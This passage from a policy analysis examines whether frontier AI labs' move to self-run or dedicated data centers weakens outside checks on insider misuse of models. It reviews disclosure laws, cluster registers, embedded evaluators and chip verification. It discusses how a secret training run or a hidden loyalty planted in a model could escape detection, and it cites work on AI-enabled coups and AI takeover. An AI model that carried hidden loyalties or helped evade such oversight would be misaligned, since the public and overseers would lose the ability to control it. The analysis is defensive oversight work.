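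### How on-site power changes the evidence

In mid-May 2026, Colossus 2 still had no electricity from the grid, according to Cleanview, so the Memphis utility had no meter readings for the site. But the turbines powering it made its capacity easier to estimate, because anyone with a sharp enough image could count them. Cleanview estimated their total capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts. Dividing that by 1.4 to account for cooling and losses gives about 930 megawatts of IT power, close to Epoch AI's June figure of 946 megawatts.

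That calculation assumes that all the turbines could run at once and that xAI kept few spares. It also gives only the plant's capacity, not its actual output. Emissions monitoring might have shown how much the turbines ran, but Gizmodo reported that nobody was monitoring their pollution because the state had exempted them from permits. On-site generation can therefore indicate a data center's size without showing how heavily the company uses it.

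### Tenants, shared buildings and secrecy

Even a perfect estimate of a data center's capacity may not show who uses it. Epoch AI says the arrangements between AI companies and their cloud providers at individual sites are often secret. Its *Google Omaha* entry still lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user, although the site's cooling towers are well measured. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that a system's location does not show who uses it, since many customers work remotely.

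Photographs show even less when companies share a building. At Colossus 2, the machines that SpaceX and Anthropic use share a power plant and cooling system, so an analyst can't tell from a photograph where Anthropic's share ends or whether SpaceX reassigns machines from one user to another. Outsiders could estimate the split only from the companies' own disclosures.

Confidentiality agreements with local officials, like OpenAI's in Effingham County, Georgia, mostly delay when the public learns who is behind a project. They can't hide cleared land, which shows up in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, and builders still need permits. But a permit may name only a subsidiary. The Southaven applications came from MZX Tech, and an outsider would have had to work out that it was an xAI subsidiary. One clue was the companies' shared address in Palo Alto, California, which appears in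 the NAACP's notice.

In the Southaven lawsuit, a Defense Department official told the court that xAI uses Colossus 2 "to train and upgrade its Grok models", including ones the military uses, ESG Dive reported. A satellite image couldn't show this, but the official's statement doesn't identify a particular training run or the person who ordered it.

Better images would not remove this limit, because the roof, fans and turbines would look the same if someone diverted chips from an approved job to a secret one. As the previous section explained, detecting training from a building's power supply takes at least two readings a second, while Epoch AI's entry for Colossus 2 draws on five high-resolution images taken over more than a year.

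### What the stock listings added

SpaceX's prospectus disclosed two turbine purchases, along with the chip counts and power figures that Epoch AI used. On April 30, 2026, about two weeks after the NAACP sued, SpaceX agreed to buy mobile gas turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, according to Cleanview. SpaceX had separately ordered $925 million of turbines for delivery or payment through 2029.

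Anthropic's prospectus gave more detail about contracts than about locations, and did not name the company's first Anthropic Direct facility. SpaceX kept its full contracts with Anthropic private.

Neither company's filings list individual workloads, and their spending totals are too broad to reveal one. At the rates Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in May, a secret ten-week run on 50,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $270 million. That is about 3 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, and it would look like ordinary research spending in the published accounts.

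## What the law requires labs and operators to disclose

Securities law requires companies to tell investors what they spend. No federal rule in force in December 2026 requires a company to report that it has a large computing cluster or to disclose what it runs there. The main American and European AI laws apply to model developers and mostly concern the models. They place no similar duties on cloud providers or the owners of large sites.

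### The 2023 executive order and the cloud customer rule

For about a year, the United States required owners to report large computing clusters. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to have the Commerce Department collect reports. Companies developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

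A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could together perform 10^20 operations a second. At an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, the threshold was equal to

10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 is now more than five times that size and Colossus 2 about 22 times. The order did not specify 8-bit numbers. If performance were measured on 16-bit numbers, the threshold would be about 100,000 H100s, which both sites also exceed.

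These duties covered models that a company never meant to release and owners with no outside customers. But each company wrote its own report, so an insider who kept a training run secret from colleagues would also have kept it out of the report. The cluster reports gave only the size of a site, not its workloads.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports. According to Mondaq, it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct.

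A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the Commerce Department when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but appears never to have issued a final rule. Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so the department could still revive them.

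California nearly imposed a broader duty on operators in 2024. SB 1047 would have required anyone running a cluster of about the same size to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a very large model, and to be able to cut off their computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It imposes the most duties on those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are all well above that.

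These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

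SB 53 covers unreleased models. A large developer's framework must address risks from using its models internally, and the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's open records law.

These reports could still omit an insider's actions. The summaries cover assessments the company has made, which would not include a model its assessors don't know about. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It includes help with biological or chemical weapons, a model escaping its developer's control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It might not cover an executive closely directing an obedient model for political or financial gain.

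The whistleblower rules may be more useful against an insider. Large developers must give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers. They must share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except for any whom a report accuses. At SpaceX, however, a report accusing Musk would go to directors who depend on his votes. A technician at Oracle or Fluidstack who noticed something odd would have no right to use the developer's channel, because the technician would not be its employee.

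### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and they amended it in 2026. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended act follows SB 53 closely, including in how it treats internal use. Like SB 53, it does not require the owner of a cluster to register it.

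The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold: since August 2025 it has presumed that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it, which can be before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The model's technical documentation must include the computing and energy used in training. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

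The act applies to American labs because they offer their models in Europe. It generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A lab that kept a model entirely to itself could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the model.

A different European law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires owners of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy and water use to an EU database every year. The threshold is low enough to include many ordinary data centers, but the reports cover efficiency rather than workloads. Sites in Texas or Tennessee do not have to file them.

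### Federal measures of 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. Mondaq attributes this change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2, told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models".

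Under the order, a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it places no reporting duty on developers, cloud providers or site owners. The blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. To request a test of an unreleased model, a developer would first have to tell the government about it.

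The companies made further promises on September 29 in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Musk signed for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls cover training as well as deployment, so the accord applies to models before release.

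The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves". The company sends the reports to its own board, not to the government.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes government approval before a model's release as the administration's current approach in practice, despite the June order's statement on licensing. An audit that compared a cluster's records with the list of approved projects could find an undisclosed training run, but one limited to known models would probably miss it.

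| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | What, and to whom | Unreleased models used internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Developers; holders of large clusters | Training, security and tests; cluster location and size; to the Commerce Department | Included |
| Cloud customer rule | Proposed January 2024; apparently never final | Cloud providers | Large training runs by foreign customers; to the Commerce Department | Included if a foreign customer trained them |
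| SB 53 | In force | Large developers | Framework and release reports to the public; incidents and internal-use summaries to the state | Included |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers | Framework to the public; incidents to the state | Included, on California's model |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Developers offering models in the EU | Large models, documentation and incidents; to the Commission | Mostly excluded |
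| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Developers that choose to take part | Access to models with strong hacking abilities; to federal agencies | Only if the developer offers them |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal teams and outside auditors | Whether controls work; to a board committee | Included during training |

### When a lab is its own cloud provider

If Congress required cloud providers to report every customer, American or foreign, that trained a very large model, a lab that used only its own machines would have no provider to report it. Nobody would have to report that lab's training unless the law also covered labs that supply their own computing power.

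The table shows who would report under three kinds of rule. The last row assumes that OpenAI decides to own and operate Project Camellia, its planned campus in Georgia.

| Work and site | Rule for developers | Rule for cloud providers | Rule for owners of large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Abilene | OpenAI | Oracle | Oracle |
| Claude at Colossus | Anthropic | SpaceX | SpaceX |
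| Grok at Colossus 2 | SpaceX | Nobody | SpaceX |
| OpenAI's models at Camellia | OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI |

Under a provider rule, SpaceX could therefore have to report on Anthropic's training at Colossus 2 but not on its own, even if both ran in the same building. The 2024 proposal would have covered neither, because SpaceX and Anthropic are both American companies.

A lab might also satisfy a badly written rule by putting its data centers in a subsidiary and calling the subsidiary its provider. The reports would then come from people who answered to the lab's own chief executive. Under SB 53, a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, and a rule for providers could use a similar test to identify reports that are not independent.

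Requiring the owner to report solves only part of the problem. Under the 2023 order, SpaceX would have had to report the size of Colossus 2, which outsiders can already estimate. But an official who wanted to know whether someone at SpaceX was misusing Grok would still have had to rely on SpaceX's own account of how it used the machines.

### Federal land in Pike County

Part of OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio is on land that the US Department of Energy controls, but there is no public sign that this gives the government access to information about the computing done there. The department's announced role concerns the land and an existing water system. The yearly report that OpenAI promised for the site will cover local hiring, community investment, water and energy. A landowner may keep the right to enter for safety or environmental reasons, but its staff would see the server racks and not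 what runs on them.

The government could have asked for more as a condition of using federal land. An order that Biden signed in January 2025 linked AI data centers on federal sites to commitments on security and cooperation with government evaluations of models, but Trump revoked it that July. Investigators who suspect a crime can still seek a warrant for a company's records, whether the site is on federal or private land.

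### A register of large clusters

The simplest way to cover owner-operators would be to bring back the cluster reports of 2023 with a few added facts. Each entry could give the cluster's location and capacity and name the owner of the chips, the cluster operator and the main users. For Lake Mariner in New York and Pike County, such a register would show who has administrative access, which no public document does now.

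Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the locations and sizes of many of the largest sites, so the concern that such a register would give spies and saboteurs a list of targets is a weak reason to keep this information from the government. The register doesn't need network layouts or security arrangements, which are more sensitive.

The cost would be small for companies of this size, which would already know every figure the register required. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene and the two Colossus sites imply that 50,000 H100-equivalents cost roughly $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion to install, so a startup could not cross that threshold by accident.

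An auditor could use the register to learn how many machines to ask about, which would make it harder for a lab to leave part of a cluster out of its records. The register would not reveal a secret job on approved machines.

### Reports of training runs

A second proposal would require labs to report each large training run, including runs for internal use. It could also require a named officer to sign each report. An executive hiding a run would then have to file a false statement or persuade someone else to sign one, which would create a legal risk even if no machine detected the run.

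The threshold is difficult to set. On November 30, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, criticized a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that it was about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models and would burden smaller developers, while large labs could easily absorb the expense.

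He has a point about cost, but a threshold near the training compute of today's leading models would leave much hidden work unreported. The hypothetical secret run on 50,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^25 operations in about a week but take almost two years to reach 10^27. A low threshold combined with a minimum revenue would spare small companies without exempting large labs. SB 53 already combines the two kinds of test, with limits of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

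Any such threshold would also miss an insider who misused an existing model without training a new one.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Sacks was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control of the overall pace of development. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

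The embedded evaluators matter most for insider misuse. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out a plan that included slower improvement in AI capabilities and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. Anthropic unilaterally committed to taking in such evaluators and has begun working with some. An evaluator inside the building can talk to staff and ask why machines are busy, which a regulator reading quarterly summaries can't do. But an ordinary employee may know nothing about a secret project, so employee-like access may not be enough. The evaluator would need the full list of jobs on the cluster, the operator's own measurements to check it against, and a way to report to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

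As of early December, three competing bills would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations instead.

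The SAFE draft would also let the government limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is presumably one of those inputs, and the government would struggle to enforce a limit on it without knowing how much each lab has. The draft could therefore lead to something like a register of computing clusters, even if Congress never explicitly voted for one.

Outside audits already had some support from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest labs and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within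 hours. The three newer bills leave stronger state laws in place, so a federal system would not have to replace California's internal-use reports.

Embedded evaluators add a security risk, because each one is another person with access to valuable secrets whom a rival or foreign government might recruit. A lab could reduce that risk by letting evaluators read job records and question staff without copying model weights. Embedded evaluators would also cost more than a register, since each lab would need several people with rare skills all year round.

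When the lab chooses the evaluators, their independence is also in doubt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. This objection supports having someone outside the company appoint Anthropic's evaluators and decide how long they stay, though it does not show that the evaluators are useless.

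### Verification through the chips

Chips that sign records of their work could give evaluators evidence unedited by the lab's managers. The technology is still immature, and it depends on a complete count of machines, which a register could supply.

Companies would worry that signed records could expose their research methods. A cautious design would report only how many chips a job used and how long it ran, and keep the code and data private. Verification does not require a remote off switch, and adding one would create a larger danger, because a hacker or government that gained control of it could stop the work of hospitals and businesses along with a suspicious training run.

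### Government power and the alternative of liability

Evaluators who answer to the government would give it considerable power over the labs. Officials could use their access to the labs to learn trade secrets or put pressure on a company they disliked. They might also overlook misuse that served their own purposes. The government already has its own interests in this industry. The military uses Grok, and the Justice Department sided with xAI over the Southaven turbines. Pillsbury, an American law firm, notes that the department also intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

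That is a reason to divide the information among several bodies, since one official would find it harder to hide a report that several bodies had received. A federal agency might hold the register and an independent organization might employ the evaluators. Courts or a congressional committee could then review what both had found.

Sacks wants product liability, not an approval system, to discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called fears of AI harming people "a panic". Liability gives a company a reason to supervise its staff, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over records. But a plaintiff has to know about the harm and suspect its cause, which usually happens after the damage is done. A secret internal model also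 may not count as a product.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor. It would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, government evaluators would probably arrive in mid-2028, the year OpenAI expects the first power at both Pike County and Camellia.

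## Whether the move weakens a check on insiders

The people best placed to misuse a frontier lab's strongest models work at the lab. The companies that supply its computers are among the few outsiders who might get in their way. The argument that self-directed sites weaken this check rests on four claims:

1. Much of the labs' compute has moved away from the hyperscalers.
2. The hyperscalers could see misuse of that compute and would have stopped it.
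3. The companies that run the new sites can do less about misuse, or are less willing to.
4. Nobody else fills the gap.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the underlying worry. People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. AI systems that could do the same work might not refuse. The paper describes three dangers. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, someone could hide such a loyalty in systems that other people then adopt, or a small group could keep much stronger AI to itself. Davidson also discusses the paper in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

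An outside cluster operator could help detect only some kinds of misuse by insiders. The operator might notice an insider running very capable AI on a large scale, because that takes many chips. But an insider who slipped a hidden loyalty into a model during an approved training run might need almost no extra computing, and the operator's readings would look normal whoever owned the machines.

An online commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If so, stopping the insider early would reduce both risks.

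### How much compute has moved

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute each lab used in December 2025: 1,743,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1,190,000 for Anthropic and 615,000 for xAI. These estimates are highly uncertain, and Anthropic's ranges from 842,000 to 1,717,000. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used. xAI was the only major company devoted to AI development that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

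The table combines these estimates with each lab's capacity and contract figures. Its rows measure different things at different dates, so they can't be added together. For example, Abilene counts toward both OpenAI's running capacity and its planned capacity.

| | Hyperscalers and other clouds | Dedicated or rented sites that another company runs | Sites the lab runs or might run |
|---|---|---|---|
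| OpenAI, running, end of 2025 | About 85% | 15%, at Abilene | None known |
| OpenAI, planned campuses | Not included | About 9.3 GW, at the seven Stargate sites | About 13.2 GW, in Pike County and at Camellia |
| OpenAI, contracts | $250 billion to Microsoft | No comparable total | No comparable total |
| Anthropic, running or due, end of 2026 | About 70% | About a quarter, at Colossus | 1% to 4%, at Lake Mariner |
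| Anthropic, planned for 2028 | Not broken down | Not broken down | About 1.8 GW of more than 15 GW |
| Anthropic, contracts | $276.2 billion (31%) | Up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX (13%) | $125.2 billion for Anthropic Direct (14%) |
| xAI, running, end of 2025 | Up to 10% | None known | At least 90%, at Colossus |
| xAI, planned | None known | None known | 1,531 MW at Colossus 2, partly for tenants |

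OpenAI's 15 percent is the 255,000 H100-equivalents in Abilene's first two buildings divided by the company's total of 1,743,000. The share has probably changed little since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites some forecasters who expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Six of Abilene's eight buildings would account for about 0.9 of the site's planned 1.2 gigawatts, or 15 to 18 percent of OpenAI's forecast total.

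For Anthropic, most of the shift is to SpaceX. Colossus 1 has 340 megawatts of IT power, and Anthropic's original share of Colossus 2 was about 215 megawatts, assuming it rented 100,000 of the 440,000 GPUs there. The roughly 220,000 GPUs that the larger contracts may have added would use about 473 megawatts at the same rate. In total,

340 + 215 + 473 ≈ 1,030 megawatts of IT power.

Adding 40 percent for cooling and losses gives about 1.4 gigawatts, or 24 to 29 percent of the forecast. This assumes that SpaceX delivers the last of the machines in December, as Anthropic expected. By the same method, the 42 to 126 megawatts running at Lake Mariner in early November make up 1 to 4 percent of the forecast.

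The shift looks bigger when measured by spending than by power. Anthropic apparently paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the $9.9 billion that Sean estimates it spent on compute. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium for Colossus, which would explain why SpaceX's share of the spending is so much larger than its share of the power.

The contract row covers an even later period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November 10 amendment raised its total commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The table's percentages use the earlier total and leave about 42 percent unassigned. That portion includes chip leases, neocloud contracts, buildings and power, and some of it could overlap with the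 Anthropic Direct rent. If Google also hosts the $125 billion to $150 billion of extra TPU capacity that Anthropic left out of its total, the three hyperscalers' share would rise to about 40 percent.

OpenAI's move looks even smaller if Oracle counts as a hyperscaler, because its move to Abilene was then from one hyperscaler's machines to another's. Epoch AI counts Oracle among the five largest hyperscalers, with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and estimates that together they owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of the increase came from chips that Google and Meta use themselves, so it doesn't directly measure where the labs compute, but it gives no sign of a general retreat from large cloud companies.

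OpenAI's planned sites in Pike County and at Camellia could change this. If OpenAI runs the machines there, it would operate about 59 percent of the capacity planned across those two sites and the Stargate campuses. Neither site will have power before 2028, but OpenAI expects its total capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. It will therefore probably reach that size while still using machines that other companies run.

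Averages can also understate the risk, because an insider may be able to choose where to run a job. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of GPT-4-scale models at once. A secret run on 50,000 H100-equivalents would need only 3 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or 4 percent of Anthropic's. Strict supervision of 90 percent of a lab's machines would do little to prevent such a run if the insider could use the other 10 percent.

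### What the hyperscalers did with their access

The strongest objection to the argument is that the old check may never have worked. Cloud companies have the records and the technical means to stop a job, but they generally do not inspect what a customer is computing. No cloud provider is publicly known to have stopped a frontier lab's work because it suspected one of the lab's own people. Microsoft acted against the Israeli military unit in 2025 only after a newspaper report.

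The hyperscalers also profited from the labs they might have had to question. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had a large stake in Anthropic's success. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19 percent of the roughly $578 billion of cloud services that Amazon's customers had ordered but not yet received.

The long contracts may make a supplier a little more willing to ask awkward questions, because Anthropic can't leave Amazon just over an unwelcome inquiry. But suspending machines on suspicion alone might seriously breach the contract, so Amazon would probably investigate for a long time before it acted.

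A supplier would not necessarily side with a lab's overseers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to employees who wanted to follow. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The episode shows that a company that depends on a lab can strengthen the lab's chief executive against the people who are supposed to supervise him. The board had not accused Altman of misusing a model, however, so the episode doesn't show how Microsoft would respond to misuse.

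Even an inattentive cloud company keeps records that an insider at the lab would find hard to alter. Investigators could use them months later to learn when a cluster was busy and which accounts used it. An insider who knows about these records may also be more cautious. A lab that runs its own machines holds the records itself, and a powerful executive may be able to have them changed or deleted.

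The hyperscalers were therefore a possible check, but there is little sign that they acted as one. Heim and colleagues' proposal would have required them to look, but no such requirement became law. A lab that leaves a hyperscaler removes that possible check, along with records that outsiders could examine later.

### Oracle, Fluidstack and SpaceX as operators

| | Oracle at Abilene | Fluidstack at Lake Mariner | SpaceX at Colossus, for Anthropic |
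|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the lab | Owes 15 years of rent on the buildings and owns chips for OpenAI | Five known projects serve Anthropic | About a third of its revenue comes from Anthropic |
| Access to the machines | Administers the cluster | Not disclosed | Administers the cluster |
| Technical power to stop one job | Yes | Only if it has administrative access | Yes |
| Independence from the lab | Separate company with other cloud customers | Contractor whose services Anthropic pays for | Competitor with its own use for the machines |

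Oracle has about as much power to check insiders at Abilene as Microsoft had on Azure. It may be less willing to use that power, because so much of its expansion depends on OpenAI. By Epoch AI's April count, Oracle will own the hardware at five Stargate campuses that total 8.1 gigawatts, out of a little over 9 gigawatts in all. It would have trouble finding new tenants quickly for even a few of those sites, and an executive at OpenAI would know it. Microsoft's much broader business made it less dependent on OpenAI, although its stake in the company gave it a different reason to avoid a confrontation.

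Fluidstack's position is the weakest. Global Data Center Hub describes Anthropic's dedicated facilities as "operated on its behalf". Such a company ordinarily takes instructions from the lab, and Anthropic might replace it if the contract allows. Fluidstack's employees could still refuse to hide something they found, or report it to the authorities. But they would risk the company's largest known set of projects, and they may not have the access to find anything.

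SpaceX has full access to the machines and the strongest motive to distrust Anthropic, but it also needs the income. According to Measured AI, Anthropic's original contracts and Google's contract would together bring in about $26 billion a year at full capacity, several times what SpaceX's AI segment earned in 2025. If SpaceX treated Anthropic unfairly, Google might worry about getting the same treatment, and after December 31, 2026, either company can end Google's contract on 90 days' notice.

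Measured AI considers the rentals partly an admission that Grok has underperformed, since a lab that needed all its machines would not have rented more than half of the cluster to others. If so, SpaceX would rather keep Anthropic's money than take back the machines, at least while Grok's computing needs remain modest.

None of this applies to SpaceX's own work on Grok, which has no outside operator. The same may become true of OpenAI in Pike County and at Camellia. Those sites would then lose the check that comes from separating the people who choose the work from the people who run the machines, however willing either group might have been to speak up.

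### Chip makers, utilities, investors and staff

If the operator is part of the lab, others would have to catch the misuse. Chip makers have almost no power over chips already installed, though they have great power over future capacity. Nvidia could refuse to sell SpaceX more GPUs, but SpaceX could still run a secret job on the ones it has. Nvidia will help design and test the Pike County site, and its engineers may learn how the cluster manages jobs, but that is different from having staff there to review the jobs.

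Utilities can intervene only bluntly, and at the Colossus cluster they could restrict the machines that Anthropic rents much more easily than those that SpaceX uses itself. Measured AI found that Colossus 1 is the only building in the cluster with firm power from the grid, supplied by Memphis's public utility and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. The authority's board had to approve each block of that power, as it must for any firm supply above 100 megawatts. Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1. SpaceX trains Grok at Colossus 2 and in the neighboring Southaven building, which run on gas turbines across the state line.

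At SpaceX, investors can't overrule Musk. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders will also have limited power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and is held by a company that Anthropic's seven founders own. Other employees will receive shares that carry votes only on certain matters.

However, the founders will not choose most of Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees are meant to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. They could elect a board willing to dismiss a chief executive who was misusing Claude. SpaceX has no comparable body. But the trustees can act only if they learn of the misuse, and the trust has no machines of its own on which to detect it. The trust and an outside data center operator would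 both be more effective checks if the operator reported to the trust as well as to management.

Employees are the most likely to notice misuse. They know which projects exist, why machines are unavailable and who has been asking for odd permissions. Davidson and his colleagues worry that AI will replace these people. A lab whose AI systems write the code, schedule the jobs and repair the cluster has fewer employees who could refuse to take part. The same could happen at Oracle or SpaceX if they automate their data center operations, so outside operators are not a permanent safeguard.

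The federal government is also an outsider with leverage. According to Measured AI, the Colossus 2 and Southaven buildings run classified work for the military, which uses a government version of Grok to help select targets. The Defense Department therefore has a strong interest in knowing that nobody has tampered with Grok. But classified work could also help an insider hide what they were doing, because most employees would not have clearance to ask what a job was for.

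No current law makes up for the loss of an outside operator, and lenders would seldom learn of misuse through their ordinary rights. Anthropic still has its trust and several outside operators, so the claim that nothing else makes up for the loss is too strong there. The claim is closer to true of SpaceX, where employees might still speak up but no owner or director can overrule Musk.

### More companies at each site

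The move could also strengthen the check, because it has brought in more companies. Ordinary cloud rental involves mainly the lab and its provider. At Lake Mariner, Anthropic relies on TeraWulf, Fluidstack, Google, Broadcom and a company that owns the chips, and lenders finance several of them. All of those companies have employees who don't work for Anthropic and might hear what its insiders are doing.

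Extra witnesses add little if none of them can see the machines at work. Suppose that five such companies each had a 2 percent chance of noticing a secret job, and that their chances were independent. The chance that at least one noticed would be

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 percent.

One cluster operator with a 30 percent chance of noticing would be a better check than all five outside companies combined. These numbers are invented, but the operator would still be the better check unless the outside companies were far more observant than landlords or lenders usually are.

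Spreading work across several cluster operators is more promising. When Microsoft supplied all of OpenAI's compute, one complacent or dishonest provider would have been enough to let misuse pass. Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 Anthropic was using Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and that it soon added SpaceX. An insider who wanted to use a large part of Anthropic's total compute would have to get past several companies with no reason to protect one another.

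A smaller job needs only one supplier, though, and the insider would prefer the one that watches least. Someone who controlled Anthropic's software for distributing jobs might be able to send the job there. So using many operators protects well against a very large diversion but poorly against one that fits inside a single site.

Data center operators that compete with the lab they host have a further reason to look for misconduct. SpaceX or Google could gain customers by exposing misconduct at Anthropic, and neither would be embarrassed by it as a close partner might be. Anthropic knows this, and the obvious response is to encrypt more and disclose less. Rivalry could therefore make detection either more or less likely.

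### When the owner of the machines is the danger

A compute supplier that can stop an insider at a lab can also stop the whole lab. SpaceX could use this power to damage a competitor, and Musk has already claimed a right to take back Anthropic's machines on grounds he might judge for himself. Anthropic could lose a quarter of its compute without having done anything wrong, and would struggle to replace it on short notice.

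Cutting Anthropic off would also concentrate compute in SpaceX's hands. In June 2026 the two Colossus sites had about 1,388,000 H100-equivalents between them. Anthropic was renting roughly 526,000 of these, by the same estimate of its share of Colossus 2, which left about 862,000 for SpaceX and its other users. If SpaceX had taken back Anthropic's share, that figure would have risen by

526,000 ÷ 862,000 ≈ 61 percent.

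One danger described in *AI-enabled coups* is that a small group could have far stronger AI than anyone else. An owner that cited safety to take a rival's machines could move closer to having that advantage.

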